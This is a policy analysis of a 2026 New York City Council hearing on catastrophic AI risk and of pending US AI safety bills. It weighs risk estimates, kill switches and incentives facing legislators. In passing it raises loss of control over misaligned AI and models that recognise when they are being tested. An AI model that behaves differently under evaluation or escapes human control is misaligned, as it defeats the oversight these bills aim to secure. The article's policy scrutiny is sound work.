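Legislators pressed companies hardest for a guarantee at a New York City Council hearing. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* reports that the hearing was a rare gathering of all 51 members. One bill the Council was considering would prohibit the sale or use of certain AI models in the city unless a third party had checked them and a person could shut them down, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. Other bills covered incident reports, lawsuits by people harmed by AI, and whistleblowers.

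Meta agreed to attend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed only after the Council threatened to subpoena them, and SpaceX's AI unit did not attend despite receiving a subpoena, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'* (2026). The witnesses testified under oath. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy executives. Only Anthropic sent someone whose job was testing models, Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for dangerous capabilities.

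KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Council Speaker Julie Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst catastrophic scenario. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered, "I don't know". Dwyer added that it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable", and said companies should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Menin called this answer "flippant at best". None of the four companies gave a figure, and she concluded for the record that none of them could.

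She also asked about Altman's remark to Politico, published the day before, that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits. In *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, Dugan describes this exchange as one of the tensest moments. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to benefit. Altman's remark and Dwyer's reply are hard to reconcile without knowing which risks OpenAI considers unacceptable.

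The former insiders were far more definite. Coxon said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and a slowdown. The companies gave the Council no estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Coxon, a critic of the industry, did give one, but it rested on his own judgement, as a company's would have.

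Coxon also raised doubts about a measure backed by Menin, who had asked him to testify. She was promoting a package that included a "kill switch" for rogue systems. He told the Council that such tools might help in the short term but were unlikely to keep people safe in the long run, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

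He was less careful when he said that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet". People control AI systems well enough for millions of ordinary tasks. The evidence better supports the claim that nobody can guarantee control of the most capable ones. That claim is less quotable, but a company can't refute it with an example of a chatbot behaving well.

The bills had not become law in the days after the hearing, and by early December there was no news of a vote on them. In November, the Council passed a different technology bill by 44 votes to 5. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* describes a ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods. One investigation had found price differences of up to 23%. Menin sponsored that bill too, so both cases involve the same sponsor and the same Council.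 But the pricing law is much simpler and may have been ready sooner.

### Did the Council need a number?

Menin had good reason to ask. A legislator who doesn't know whether a danger is closer to 20% or to one in a million can't compare it with other demands for money or attention. Other hazardous industries use such figures. American aviation rules, for example, aim to keep catastrophic failures of an aircraft system below about one per billion flight hours.

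Dwyer's reply also has something to it. If every plausible figure leads to the same decision, arguing about the figure wastes time. Whether that is so depends on the measure under discussion. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that a measure removes, and C what the measure costs. The expected benefit is p × r × L, so the measure is worth its cost if

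p > C / (r × L)

Take a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, and three measures with invented costs and effects:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | $10 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| Independent audits | $1 billion | 10% | 1% |
| A long pause in development | $100 billion | 50% | 20% |

Incident reports are easily worthwhile at any of Dwyer's three figures. Audits break even at 1% and are clearly worthwhile at 10%, while the pause breaks even only at 20%. A council can therefore require incident reports without estimating the probability, but it needs at least a rough estimate to decide on a pause. This simple calculation ignores side effects, such as a rival overtaking during the pause, and it puts a price on extinction. If the loss is large enough, almost any measure is worthwhile at almost any probability,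 and a legislator then needs an estimate to reject far-fetched warnings.

The objection that any number would be meaningless is stronger. Nobody can repeat the next decade many times to measure how often disaster occurs. In 2023, Musk put the chance that AI will kill everyone at "above zero" but low, and three years later Coxon put the chance of loss of control above one half. Their claims differ in wording and date, but no available test would show whose was nearer the truth. A company's figure would be just as hard to test, and plaintiffs would cite a sworn estimate of 5% in the next lawsuit. The silence in New York could reflect honest ignorance, legal caution, or both.

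Menin could have asked for forecasts that can be checked later, such as the chance that a company's agents will break into an outside organisation within the next year. Forecasters often score such answers by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A company that says 10% scores 0.81 if a break-in happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, and lower is better. After a dozen such questions, a legislator would begin to see which companies' confidence is justified. Poor scores would be a reason to doubt a company's reassurances, though good scores on break-ins wouldn't prove that it can forecast extinction.

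She could also have asked what would count as an "extremely strong case", the standard Dwyer had set, who would judge it, and whether OpenAI had one for the models it was then training. If a 1% risk is unacceptable and the company doesn't know how large the risk is, it needs some other reason to believe the risk is below 1%, and the Council needed to hear that reason.

### China, motives and experts who disagree

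Politicians who resist the warnings have arguments that deserve an answer. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, seemingly meaning that such a request makes no sense on its face. But companies can gain from alarm, so some suspicion of chief executives is reasonable. It applies less well to Coxon and Kokotajlo, who no longer work for those companies, though they may still want attention or vindication. Suspicion also applies to people who dismiss the danger. The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* mentions that Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the concerns, and his company sells the chips.

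Competition with China is a more serious objection. A law that slowed only American companies could shift the same dangers to a country where American legislators have no say. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, arguing that a single national standard would help the US keep pace with China. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors and lawmakers in both parties objected, many on legal grounds.

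Menin put this problem to Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. He answered that China was not the only possible adversary, because there was a reasonably high chance that American companies were building another one, misaligned AI, which would be everyone's enemy. If he is right about that chance, winning the race brings little benefit, since the winner can't control the AI it builds, but the lead matters a great deal if misalignment turns out to be easy to prevent. His answer therefore depends on the probability of misalignment, which nobody in the room could supply. It also doesn't explain how to get China to slow down, which a city council can't do.

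Disagreement among experts gives legislators another reason, or at least an excuse, to wait. During the debate over SB 1047, a senator could find a famous computer scientist to support either vote. But the experts disagreed more about the remedy than about what anyone could guarantee. Montgomery's claim that the systems were under control looks weaker in hindsight, and in New York none of the companies offered a quantified version of it. Legislators could have acted on the narrower point that nobody can yet guarantee the safety of the most capable models, even while experts were still debating the risk of extinction.

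### Information or incentives

García Martínez's experience suggests that legislators fail to act because they lack information. British members of parliament typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. Several parliamentarians told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

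Ignorance doesn't explain Congress's slowness as well. By late 2026, senators had been listening to experts for more than three years, and the House had a detailed 269-page draft. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11. The bills assigned to the Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in AI, called the process "frustratingly slow".

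Committee chairs have an interest in keeping AI work in their own committees. The November roundup by Lau and colleagues cites reports that some incoming Democratic leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their committees. A member can believe everything an expert says and still prefer that her own committee handle the issue, even if that takes another year.

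Events in the autumn of 2026 help a little to distinguish the two explanations, because incentives changed faster than knowledge. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The figure is hard to interpret because the poll combined the two issues, so it would count voters angry about their electricity bills as well as those who fear extinction. Still, many of the winners have promised investigations and new laws, and little in their statements depends on evidence that wasn't available in the summer.

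Lack of information probably matters most for the quality of a law. A legislator who thinks engineers program a model's behaviour may vote for a shutdown switch and believe he has solved the problem. Incentives have more influence on whether a vote happens. In November, more than two dozen House members formed an AI safety caucus that plans to help write bills and examine the causes of AI incidents for Congress. The caucus could keep members better informed, but it can't force a committee chair to schedule a hearing.

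### The laws and bills in early December 2026

SB 53 was in force in California. New York State had also enacted a frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Congress, the proposals differed most in what anyone would have to show before the government could stop a company:

| Federal bill | Main requirement | What it takes to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published risk plans, incident reports and outside review | The commerce secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
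| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Government testing before release | The developer fails to take part in the tests |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to shut a system down | Certain catastrophic incidents, after which the homeland security secretary can order a shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a federal agency exists | Nothing further, since the ban applies without a finding about a particular model |

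Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to prove danger, much as the Thiokol engineers were expected to on the night before Challenger's launch. A researcher's report that a model recognises its tests would give the commerce secretary a reason to worry, but hardly proof of imminent catastrophe. The superintelligence ban puts the burden of proof on developers instead, but much more would be lost if the danger is small.

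PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes another proposal, an October bill on AI risk management from three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. The article links the push in Congress to warnings from executives and to anxious voters. Like the federal whistleblower bill, all these proposals will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

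Democrats will have large majorities in the new Congress, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They will still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that get most bills past a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted. Trump has called the most serious warnings a hoax, but he also signed a voluntary safety accord with the companies in September, so he is likely to veto some bills but not certain to veto all of them.

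Trahan has rewritten the FRONTIER Act in response to the election and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. Her office had said that the June draft would override the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a House seat in November and has proposed independently verified national safety standards. California's legislators removed a similar requirement for outside audits from SB 53.
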